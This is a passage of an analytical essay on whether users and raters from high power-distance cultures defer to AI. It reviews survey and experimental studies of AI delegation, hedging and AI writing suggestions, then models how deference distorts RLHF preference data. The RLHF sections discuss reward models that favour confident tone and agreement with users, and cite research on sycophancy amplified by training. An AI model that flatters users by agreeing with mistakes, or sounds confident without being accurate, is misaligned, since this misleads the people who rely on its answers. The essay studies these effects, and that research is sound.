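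On average, 76% agreed to AI as a companion, 61% as a mental health chatbot, 50% as a teacher and 45% as a doctor. People were least willing to give AI the roles of doctor and teacher, which traditionally carry authority, and the most popular role was that of a helper. This fits the view that people prefer machines as assistants, but the reason may simply be that a wrong diagnosis does more harm than bad help with a shopping list.

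The gap between the most and least willing countries was almost 30 percentage points, even after adjustment for gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were among the more willing countries, and France, Sweden and Britain were among the less willing.

Yankouskaya and colleagues did not test whether this ranking follows power distance, although it appears to at first sight, and their model included no national characteristics. France fits the pattern poorly. Its power distance score is almost the same as Brazil's, yet people in France were much less willing than those in most countries to hand over roles to AI.

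Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest several other explanations. People may accept an AI doctor because human doctors are scarce, or prefer a chatbot for mental health problems because they fear stigma. Governments in China, India and the Gulf states present AI as a route to national progress, while public debate in Western countries focuses more on risks and rights. The researchers also suggest that cultural "tightness", or how strictly a society enforces its norms, could make a machine's rule-based decisions seem more legitimate. Tightness may overlap with power distance, but a society can enforce its norms strictly and still apply the same rules to everyone.

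Some of the 30-point gap may also come from response style, because the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content differs between countries. All four statements were worded so that agreeing meant accepting AI. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that people who accepted AI in one role tended to accept it in the others, and interpret this as a general willingness to delegate, but a general habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern.

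Even a perfect measure of willingness would not show whether premise 2 is true. A patient who lets an AI doctor diagnose her might still question the diagnosis, as many patients do with human doctors.

### When the wording sets the hierarchy

All of this evidence treats the machine's rank as something people bring from their culture, but the machine's wording can also suggest a rank. *Power Distance and Psychological Safety in LLM Counseling* (2026) reports a May 2025 experiment on this with 980 people in China. Participants imagined that they had applied for many jobs with little success and had asked a chatbot for help. Each then read one of nine replies, all with the same practical advice.

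The baseline reply gave only the advice. A commanding version introduced it as "the plan you must follow" and told the reader to carry out the steps in order. A consultative version told her that she could adjust the plan to her priorities and that she remained responsible for deciding. Other versions added a reassuring or cold tone to the baseline or to one of these two versions. Participants then rated how much the AI seemed to be giving orders, from 1 to 5. As intended, commanding wording scored higher, averaging 4.40 compared with 2.84 for consultative wording.

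The main outcome was self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can solve problems by her own efforts. Compared with the baseline, commanding wording lowered it by 0.82 points on a five-point scale, and consultative wording raised it by 0.56. Even when a commanding reply was also reassuring, people who read it scored 0.43 points below the baseline.

Some details make the size of these effects doubtful. A cold tone alone lowered self-efficacy by 0.93 points and a commanding one alone by 0.82, but the two together lowered it by only 0.37, and there is no obvious reason why combining them would do less harm. The plain baseline also seemed less bossy (2.27) than the consultative version, so the consultative version can't have raised confidence simply by sounding less like an order. Telling people that the decision is theirs may help in some other way.

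The experiment did not measure whether people accepted the advice, looked for errors in it or corrected it. A reader who feels less capable may be less inclined to contradict the chatbot, but she might also resent its tone and ignore it. The paper suggests that people used to hierarchy might take commands as legitimate guidance, while people who value autonomy might resist them. The experiment could not test this because its participants came from only one country and it did not measure their personal power distance.

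It does show that people from a single country feel more or less in charge depending on a few sentences from the machine. A developer could therefore create or remove some of the hierarchy that premise 2 attributes to culture by changing how a model addresses its users. This also complicates comparisons between countries, because Turkish and Hindi, unlike English, have familiar and polite words for "you", and a chatbot has to choose between them. If Turkish and American users object to the same wrong answer at different rates, part of the reason may be that the answer addressed them differently.

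## Accepting and correcting AI-written text across languages and countries

Languages also differ in how they express doubt. Someone who writes "I think Spain won Euro 2024" in English may well be unsure, but Japanese speakers routinely add such phrases to many statements. If readers give a chatbot's hedges less weight in Japanese than in English, Japanese users will act on more of its doubtful answers and so seem more deferential, regardless of their attitudes to authority.

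### Bilingual speakers and an AI's hedges

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited people fluent in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Each person got 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, and saw only the opening words of an AI's answer to each, such as "It is most likely". They chose whether to use the AI's answer or look it up later. Some openings expressed strong confidence, some moderate and some weak, and a few were plain ("The answer is").

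The Japanese speakers relied on the AI more often in Japanese than in English at all three levels of confidence. In particular, they were more willing to use an answer that began with a hedge.

This design compares each person with herself. Suppose a woman uses the AI's answer 15 times out of 30 in English and 19 out of 30 in Japanese. Her attitude to authority may help explain the 15, along with her education and her opinion of AI. But if that attitude is a fixed trait, it is the same in both languages and can't explain the extra four.

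The language did change between the two halves, and language norms may be a simple explanation. Where people hedge out of habit, a hedge is weak evidence of doubt, and a statement of certainty is stronger evidence that the speaker knows because it is rarer. This would account for the higher reliance on both hedged and certain answers. General deference should also raise reliance on plain answers, which contain no hedge to discount, but Rathi and colleagues describe the increase in Japanese only for answers that expressed some degree of confidence.

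The design doesn't rule out a trait that changes with the language a person is using. A bilingual person may think in more hierarchical terms when she reads Japanese, just as people from different countries give more similar survey answers when they all answer in English. Experience may also carry over between languages. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of people writing with AI in English and Spanish, examines whether the AI's performance in one language affects how much they use it in the other. Rathi and colleagues randomised the order of the languages, so carry-over should not have favoured either language.

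### How much of the risk comes from the readers

Rathi and colleagues also report that overreliance risk was about 1.5 times as high in Japanese as in English. However, nobody in the experiment accepted a wrong answer, because nobody saw a complete answer. The researchers calculated the risk by multiplying two rates:

Overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

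The first rate comes from the bilingual speakers, and the second from a separate test in which models answered thousands of multiple-choice exam questions and indicated their confidence. The figures below are for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a strongly worded answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| A strongly worded answer is wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
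| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

If people had relied on strongly worded Japanese answers only as often as on English ones, the risk in Japanese would still have been 9.9%. More than half of the gap therefore comes from the model, whose strongly worded answers were wrong more often in Japanese. In French, people relied on the AI less than in English but still faced a higher risk. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the same human choices make the risk 2.2 times as high in Japanese as in English. This ratio can't be a measure of people's deference, because it changes with the model even when their choices stay the same.

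The reliance rates themselves don't follow power distance either. France scores higher on Hofstede's index than Japan (54) or Germany, yet people relied on strongly worded answers least in French. The comparison is loose because French speakers need not come from France. The English rate also averages all three groups of bilinguals, so the table, unlike the main comparison, partly compares different people.

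### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

Experiments that compare countries come closer to testing premise 3, that people from high power-distance countries challenge wrong outputs less. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of the writers (36 Indians and 29 Americans), GPT-4o repeatedly suggested continuations of up to ten words. The writers could press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing to ignore it.

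On average, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in each text, and American participants accepted 19%. The AI's words made up 53% of the Indians' finished texts and 42% of the Americans'. Both differences are statistically significant, but the tests treat each person's four texts as independent, which exaggerates the certainty. India scores much higher than the United States on power distance, so the direction of both differences fits premise 3.

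But most of these suggestions had no error to catch, because they were matters of opinion, such as whether biryani is delicious. The closest thing to an error was a suggestion that was untrue of the writer, and these were common. When Indians started to write about a public figure, the model almost always suggested a Western celebrity first, but none of them ended up writing about the first person it suggested. For food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Sushi appeared as a favourite in three Indian essays written with AI and in none written without it. This may mean that a few people accepted the suggestion instead of choosing for themselves, but with so few essays, the difference could easily be chance.

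Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians edited at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. With 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, this gap is well within chance. The test behind the result treats 100 random resamples of the same texts as though each were new data. A real gap would suggest that Indians took more from the AI but also corrected it more.

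Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) found the gap in reliance again in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They used the same four topics and the same model with 73 Indians and 76 Americans, each of whom wrote two texts. The AI's words made up 44% of the Indians' texts and 18% of the Americans'. Indians accepted about 10% of suggestions and Americans about 5%.

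Both experiments found the gap, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, at least among people who take paid studies on the platform Prolific, where both teams recruited. Yet the Americans in the first experiment relied on the AI about as much as the Indians in the second, which suggests that the set-up matters roughly as much as nationality. One difference in set-up is that Gao and colleagues advertised their study as a collection of personal stories from around the world, partly to discourage people from relying on the AI.

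### Why Indians might accept more suggestions

English was a second language for most of the Indian writers, and finding the right phrase in a second language takes effort. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, compared native and non-native writers of English and found that the non-native writers seemed to benefit more from seeing several suggestions at once. Agarwal and colleagues found a result that fits this explanation. Without AI, the Indian texts had a less varied vocabulary than the American ones, and with AI the difference disappeared, as it would if the suggestions supplied words the writers were looking for. Help with grammar seems less important, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts. Having Indians write in Hindi or Tamil would be a better test,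 but neither team did this.

The suggestions may also have been more useful to Indians. With AI, their average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds, while the Americans' fell from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. But everyone received a flat $2 for the study, so saving time raised a writer's hourly pay, and $2 is worth more in India.

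Agarwal and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that Indians kept accepting suggestions after the suggestions had stopped helping. Their evidence is that Indians gained less speed per accepted suggestion. But they calculated this by dividing each writer's speed by the number of suggestions the writer accepted, so accepting many suggestions almost automatically produces a low figure. They excluded texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

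Familiarity with AI could also affect how much people rely on it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people searching for information with a chatbot did worse when the chatbot's first answer was wrong if they trusted chatbots more or were more familiar with them. If the Indian participants used AI more in daily life, they might have checked its suggestions less for that reason alone. But in Gao and colleagues' study, how often people said they used AI did not significantly predict reliance.

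They found two other predictors, neither of which has much to do with hierarchy. People relied less on the AI if they were more aware of its limits, or if their own values differed more from those the researchers attributed to it. Their analysis did not include country, so these links may partly reflect other differences between Indians and Americans.

Their experiment mainly tested whether people rely less on an AI after learning that it has values of its own. Before writing, some participants saw a bar chart of GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about subjects such as family, trust and religion. Among Indians, the AI's share of the text was 36% for those who saw only this chart and 51% for those who saw no chart. Among Americans, the shares were 11% and 22%. Each group had only about 20 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

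A settled habit of obeying the AI should probably be harder to change than this. But participants may have taken the chart as a hint that the researchers wanted them to write more themselves, in which case people who defer to researchers would have relied less on the AI.

### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

A Japanese–American comparison avoids the second-language problem by having participants write in their own language. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had full-time employees write three emails to an imagined boss, one asking for a favour, one disagreeing with a decision and one refusing a task. They wrote the first email without AI. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a complete AI draft, which they could edit or ignore. One draft was direct, and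 the other was indirect and full of apologies.

The main analysis covers 86 Japanese and 89 American employees who asked for both drafts. The researchers measured reliance as the share of words in the final email that came from the draft. Americans scored about 0.94 with either draft. Japanese participants scored 0.90 with the apologetic draft and 0.87 with the direct one. Japan has the higher power distance score, so under premise 3 we would expect Japanese participants to rely on the drafts more than Americans.

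However, many more Americans than Japanese participants had already turned the AI down. Of the Japanese participants, 96.6% asked for both drafts, compared with 64.0% of the Americans. Some Americans who asked for neither said they wanted to write what they really felt, or did not trust AI with delicate matters. The comparison therefore included almost all the Japanese participants but only the Americans most comfortable with AI text.

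As a rough check, we can count everyone who did not ask for both drafts as having used no AI text. The average would then be about 0.60 for Americans (0.64 × 0.94) and 0.86 for Japanese participants (0.966 × 0.89), which reverses the order. This is slightly unfair to the Americans, because 26 people across both countries asked for just one draft, but even if all 26 were American, the American average would rise only to about 0.69.

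Japanese participants were more willing to ask for AI text, and those who received it edited it slightly more. Sakai and colleagues did not test whether the difference in editing between the countries was significant, because their predictions were about the two kinds of draft within each country. The drafts had also been translated, and although native speakers corrected unnatural phrases, any awkwardness left in the Japanese drafts would lead to more editing.

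People may readily ask AI for a draft for reasons other than deference. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 28% of Japanese.

Hierarchy may even have encouraged the editing. Sakai and colleagues suggest that an email without enough apology is riskier in a Japanese workplace, where ranks tend to be more pronounced. If so, an employee who defers to her boss would have to correct an AI draft that is too blunt, whereas premise 3 expects that same deference to suppress corrections.

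The drafts contained no deliberate factual mistakes, but if an unsuitable tone counts as a mistake, people in both countries left most of it uncorrected. Japanese emails became much more direct with the direct draft, and American emails became much more apologetic with the apologetic one.

### Catching wrong suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measure of uncorrected errors among the new experiments described here. Its 2,784 participants, all living in the United States, checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a figure "according to the AI", which the participant compared with the table and marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

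Everyone checked ten figures. The first three were all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored each person on the other seven, four of which were wrong and three correct.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes left more wrong figures uncorrected but rejected fewer correct ones than sceptical participants did. The link between attitudes and uncorrected errors remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

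People who liked AI therefore accepted more of its suggestions of both kinds. This pattern fits deference, unlike the Turkish students' results with the target finder, but it fits simple trust equally well.

Participants were much less likely to catch difficult errors. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. Many people probably let such errors pass because they didn't notice them.

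The half of participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections than the others. Their extra effort resembles that of a user who has to explain what is wrong with an answer before reporting it. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did the quality of the first three suggestions. Participants did not learn after each screen whether they had been right, which may be why three wrong figures at the start did not make them more cautious.

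The experiment can't show how countries differ, but it suggests that attitudes to AI could also explain any difference researchers find. Surveys show more trust in AI in India than in most countries. If favourable attitudes make people in India miss more errors too, Indian raters might leave more errors uncorrected even if they accept hierarchy no more than Americans do.

In the American sample, Asian American participants corrected more suggestions than Black or White participants did. This counts against the assumption that people of Asian descent defer more to machines, but it is little evidence about people who live in Asia.

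### What these experiments measured

A test of premise 3 needs a comparison between countries, a count of errors left uncorrected, and a measure of each person's power distance. The table sorts the five main experiments by these three requirements.

| Experiment | Groups or conditions compared | Errors left uncorrected | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and colleagues | The same people in two languages | Not measured, as people saw only the opening words | Not measured |
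| Agarwal and colleagues | Indians and Americans | Not measured, as most suggestions were neither right nor wrong | Not measured, but a survey covered related values |
| Gao and colleagues | Indians and Americans, with and without information about the AI's values | Not measured, for the same reason | Not measured |
| Sakai and colleagues | Japanese and Americans | Not measured, as the drafts had no seeded errors | Not measured |
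| Beck and colleagues | US residents with different attitudes to AI and different task rules | Measured | Not measured |

Premise 3 therefore remains untested for language models. The experiments support a weaker claim, that people in India use more AI-written text than Americans when it is offered, and that people in Japan ask for it more readily. In real use, some of that extra text will contain errors, so people who use more of it may pass on more errors even if they check it equally well. But this would result from how much they use AI, not from a reluctance to contradict it.

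Agarwal and colleagues could use their existing data to test whether people who value conformity accept more AI suggestions. Their participants completed a short survey of ten values, including conformity, which is related to power distance but not the same. The researchers used the survey to confirm that the Indian and American groups differed, but did not report whether conformity predicted acceptance. Analyzing each country separately would keep the second language and other national differences from distorting the result. With 36 Indian writers, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily miss a modest effect.

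## How unequal deference changes preference data

Premise 4 is that missing challenges change preference data and the models trained on it. The best test would train one model on the choices of deferential raters and another on those of raters who object freely, then compare the models' mistakes. Even without such a test, we can calculate much of the effect, because developers convert choices into scores with a known formula. The result depends heavily on what raters defer to, as well as on how deferential they are.

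### How choices become scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have the scores a and b, the chance that a rater chooses A depends only on the difference between them:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if a share p of raters choose A, the difference in scores is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If 70% of raters prefer the answer that names Spain as the winner of Euro 2024 to the one that names England, the difference is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85.

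During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as closely as possible. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that this determines the scores only up to a constant, since adding the same number to all of them changes no prediction. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, notes that the standard method also ignores who made each choice. The reward model therefore learns one set of scores for everybody, and any habit that affects the raters' choices also affects those scores.

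### Going easy on every answer

Some raters may go easy on AI in general, because they respect it or because they give high marks to everything. Such a rater adds the same amount, c, to both answers, and it cancels:

(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

She makes the same choice as a strict rater. This extends the survey finding that ranking removes response styles, and it limits the effect of premise 2 on preference data. Both answers come from an AI, so regarding AI as an authority gives a rater no reason to choose one over the other.

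When developers pool single scores, the constant doesn't cancel if strict and lenient raters score different answers. Suppose the Spain answer deserves 70 points out of 100 and the England answer 62, and that lenient raters add 10 points while strict raters add none. If strict raters see only the Spain answer and lenient raters only the England answer, the scores are 70 and 72, and the wrong answer comes out ahead. If both groups score both answers, the averages are 75 and 67, and the 8-point gap remains.

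This happens naturally when raters work in their own languages. If raters in India are lenient, answers in Hindi will receive higher scores than equally good answers in English. That should do limited harm in training, which mostly compares answers to the same question. But a developer who compares average scores between languages could conclude that the Hindi version works better.

Leniency can also erase differences at the top of a scale. Two answers that deserve 95 and 90 would both get 100 from a rater who adds 10 points.

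Raj measured such habits in PRISM's slider ratings. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the slider hid the underlying numbers so that they would not influence people. For each of 1,394 participants, Raj estimated a baseline and a slope, which is how much the participant's score rises when the reward model's score rises by one point. Adjusting for these habits reduced the error in predicting new scores by 8.6%, compared with treating everyone alike. The share of pairs predicted in the right order stayed at 68.3%, as expected when slopes are positive, because the adjustment then preserves the order of each participant's predicted scores.

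Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained the baselines and slopes. Only gender had a statistically significant effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in baselines. This is evidence against large regional differences in leniency, although each region combines countries with different power distance. Researchers can remove the baselines by turning each person's scores into pairs. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this with the same dataset.

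### Deferring to a confident tone

Deference changes a rater's choice when it is a response to something only one answer has, such as a confident tone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the England answer sounds certain and the Spain answer hesitant. Among raters who judge the content alone, 70% choose Spain, a difference of 0.85. Deferring raters judge the content equally well but take the confident tone as a sign of authority, which adds 1.0 to the England answer. For them the difference is −0.15, and only 46% choose Spain.

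If half of the raters defer, 58% of all choices favour Spain. The log-odds of 58% are 0.33, so the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks by about three fifths.

Shapira and colleagues give a formula for how an idealised version of training changes the probability of each answer. Training multiplies the original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model originally gives the two football answers equally often, and β is 3. After training, it will name Spain 93% of the time if no raters defer, 73% if half do, and 39% if all do. Stronger training pushes the first two figures towards 100% and the last towards zero, so whether the reward gap between the answers is positive or negative eventually matters more than its exact size.

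In this example, the wrong answer gets the higher score only if more than 84% of raters defer. The threshold is much lower for hard questions. If only 55% of the other raters choose the right answer, deferring raters choose it 31% of the time, and the wrong answer gets the higher score once 21% of raters defer. Unequal deference is most dangerous where raters can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The problem grows if better models make mistakes that are harder to notice.

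The example also gives a rough estimate of differences between countries. With the modest difference in power distance calculated earlier, 19% of people in one country exceed the level that 10% exceed in the other. If only these very deferential people add 1.0 for confidence, raters will choose Spain 67.6% of the time in the 10% country and 65.5% in the 19% country, with score gaps of 0.74 and 0.64. Differences between countries would then have a real but small effect on an easy question. They could matter more if one country supplied most of the raters for a language or subject.

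Deferring to confidence can help raters choose correctly. In this example, when the more confident answer is right, deferring raters choose it 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Deferring raters would be more accurate overall than the others if the more confident answer were right in more than 59% of pairs. But the reward model would still learn to reward a confident tone, and a language model can learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate. Tone would then be a weaker sign of accuracy than it was when the raters made their choices.

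### Evidence that confidence earns higher ratings

Experiments confirm that tone affects how well raters spot errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

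Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but this alone doesn't show that tone raises scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive. The error counts are stronger evidence because the researchers had their own labels to compare them with. All the crowdworkers were native English speakers, so raters don't have to come from countries with high power distance to be swayed by confident text. Premise 4 also requires that raters from those countries be swayed more, and Hosking and colleagues did not compare countries.

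Raters may be penalising doubt more than rewarding confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedges, but emphatic phrases were slightly more common in the answers they rejected. The Bradley–Terry formula treats a bonus for one answer and an equal penalty for the other identically, but the difference affects what the trained model learns. If raters mainly penalise doubt, the model would learn to omit hedges rather than add emphatic phrases.

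This makes it harder to predict how countries will differ. Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. If they also rate hedged answers more favourably in Japanese, preference data from Japan may show a smaller penalty for expressing doubt than American data, even though Japan has the higher power distance score.

Newer reward models still favour confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer contained a hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An earlier paper, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), found that reward models also favoured answers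 with a high confidence rating attached. But a reward model can also acquire a bias in its own training, so these results don't show how much of the bias came from raters.

### Agreeing with the user

Two answers may also differ in how much they agree with the user, and too much agreement led to OpenAI's 2025 rollback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. Of 23 features, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choices. The reward model trained on the data also favoured truthful answers, and this preference can conflict with the preference for agreement.

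A broader analysis found a weaker effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. They also did this separately for different kinds of claim, including moral or relationship claims that the grader judged invalid.

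| Dataset | Who chose | Gap for all claims | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. Preferred answers were only 0.1 to 2.3 points more likely than rejected ones to agree when they should not have.

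Community Alignment, which includes raters from India and Brazil, had the smallest gap. This doesn't support the idea that raters from high power-distance countries reward agreement more, though the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. A better comparison is between all Community Alignment raters and the Americans among them. On disputed factual claims, the gap was 1.1 points for all raters and −4.4 for Americans. On disputed moral claims, it was 3.3 points for all raters and 5.0 for Americans. Americans therefore rewarded agreement less on factual claims and more on moral claims, a pattern that a general national difference in deference would not produce.

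It is also unclear whether deference to AI should increase the reward for agreement. Suppose a rater mistakenly writes that England won Euro 2024, and one of the answers corrects her. If she defers to the AI, she should accept the correction more readily than a rater who trusts her own memory, which would make the data less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture, that people reward agreement most when they judge answers to their own questions, because they hold the mistaken belief in the question themselves. A rater who judges other people's questions may still prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user.

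Training can amplify a preference for agreement, whatever its source. For each of many questions, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with more mistakes on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and with fewer on the others. This supports the calculation for the football answers, in which stronger training increases or reduces agreement depending on the sign of the gap.

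### Approving an AI's draft

In some rating tasks, the rater sees a single label or draft from an AI and approves or corrects it. General respect for AI doesn't cancel out in these tasks, because there is no second AI answer that would benefit from it equally.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of every 100 drafts are wrong and raters never change a correct one. If all raters catch 80% of the errors, 4 labels in 100 stay wrong. If half of the raters are more deferential and catch only 50%, they leave 10 wrong labels in every 100 they check, and the overall figure rises to 7 in 100.

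A second check helps careful raters more than deferring ones. If raters miss errors independently, two careful raters in a row leave 0.8 wrong labels in 100, while two deferring raters leave five. That is about six times as many, up from two and a half times after a single check. The remaining mistakes come from the AI. If the AI keeps making the same kind of mistake, a model trained on these labels will learn it as a rule, whereas a tired rater's slips are more random.

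One experiment suggests that the AI's wording can have a larger effect than the invented difference between raters. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants judged an AI's moves in a puzzle. When the AI's messages were generic, participants accepted 78.3% of wrong moves and 79.0% of correct ones, so they could hardly tell them apart. They accepted 57.1% of wrong moves when the messages were more detailed. When the messages were hedged, they accepted 36.4% of wrong moves but still accepted 73.7% of correct ones.

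If raters treated drafts the same way, and 20 in 100 were wrong, they would miss about 16 errors with generic messages and about seven with hedged ones. However, the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed these hedges. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges appeared, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and only 60.1% of correct ones. The task was a game, and people who check drafts for pay have more reason to look closely. But the results suggest that a developer who finds many uncorrected errors should check what the AI told its raters before blaming the raters' culture.

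### Ties, "both bad" and majority votes

A rater who doubts a confident answer but doesn't want to overrule it may call the two answers equal. Suppose 70 of 100 raters think the Spain answer is better, but 20 of those 70 mark a tie. If the developer drops ties, 50 votes remain for Spain and 30 for England, and the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.51. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduces the gap to 0.41. If the same proportion of each side had marked ties, dropping them would have left the gap unchanged. Ties therefore distort the data mainly when one side uses them more, and a developer who sees only the total number of ties can't tell whether this happened.

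Rejecting both answers requires a judgement of quality, so leniency matters again. NVIDIA's researchers removed any comparison in which even one rater chose this option. Suppose both answers wrongly name England, and five raters judge them. If each rater has a 50% chance of rejecting both, the pair stays in the data 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the chance is only 20% because the raters are deferential, it stays 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and trains the model to prefer one wrong answer to another. With three ordinary raters and two deferential ones, it stays only 8% of the time, so under this rule a few raters who are willing to object are enough to remove most faulty pairs.

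Majority voting gives no such protection to a rater who objects alone. The table continues the example of the confident England answer, with five raters who vote independently.

| Raters who defer (illustration) | One rater chooses Spain | Majority of five chooses Spain | Score gap from single votes | Score gap from majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% | 0.85 | 1.64 |
| Half | 58% | 65% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
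| All | 46% | 43% | −0.15 | −0.29 |

Majority voting amplifies the more common choice, so it improves the labels when more than half of the choices are right and makes them worse when fewer than half are. It doesn't repair the damage from deference, since the gap still shrinks by about three fifths when half of the raters defer.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared ways of combining ratings to train AI models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to gender-related prompts, then tuned seven models to be less toxic. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.158 when they used majority votes, and by 0.039 when they kept only the items on which all raters agreed.

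Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, which could explain part of its advantage. But averaging the ratings, which leaves one label per item as voting does, reduced toxicity by 0.229. This suggests voting discards useful information about how strongly people object. The result concerns toxicity, where raters may reasonably differ, so it may not hold for factual errors.

### Do raters' traits reach the trained model?

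Ali and colleagues also tuned separate models on the ratings of different groups. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and models tuned on men's ratings produced more toxic text. Conservative raters rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberal raters did, and Black raters rated them as more emotionally aware than White raters did. Models tuned on the ratings of conservative or Black raters scored lower on emotional awareness. The differences between models were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

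This closely parallels premise 4, because models tuned on ratings from people who found less to criticise showed more of what others criticised. The groups may simply have had different standards, so this is not evidence about deference. The researchers did not compare models tuned on American and German ratings. They found that each effect was limited to the quality the raters had judged, so tolerance for one kind of fault need not make a model worse in other ways.

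Two other papers tested national differences more directly. Oh and colleagues tuned a reward model on PRISM participants from one country at a time, using seven countries that included Chile, South Africa and Israel. On average, its accuracy in predicting choices from the same country rose from 58.6% to 62.1%, although it fell in South Africa. The gain could come from national preferences, from tuning on PRISM's kind of conversation, or both. Comparing it with the gain from tuning on another country's participants would separate the two.

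In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated how well AI answers fitted their own cultures. Tuning on these ratings improved most of the models. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, rose from 6.49 to 6.89 out of 10 on questions about China and from 5.33 to 5.84 on questions about Arab culture. These ratings also gave better results than general preference data with 3 to 17 times as many examples. A few raters can therefore pass on a good deal of cultural knowledge. But the researchers asked for that knowledge, whereas premise 4 is about a habit that raters pass on without being asked.

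Vocabulary is one habit that raters can pass on to chatbots. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbots' overuse of words such as "delve" matches the preferences of the workers who give feedback. Many of these workers live in poorer countries, but the chatbots they help to train are used around the world. If raters pass on deference in the same way, it will also affect users in other countries. A user in Britain could get an overconfident answer partly because raters elsewhere were reluctant to mark such answers down.

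## User complaints and corrections as a monitoring signal

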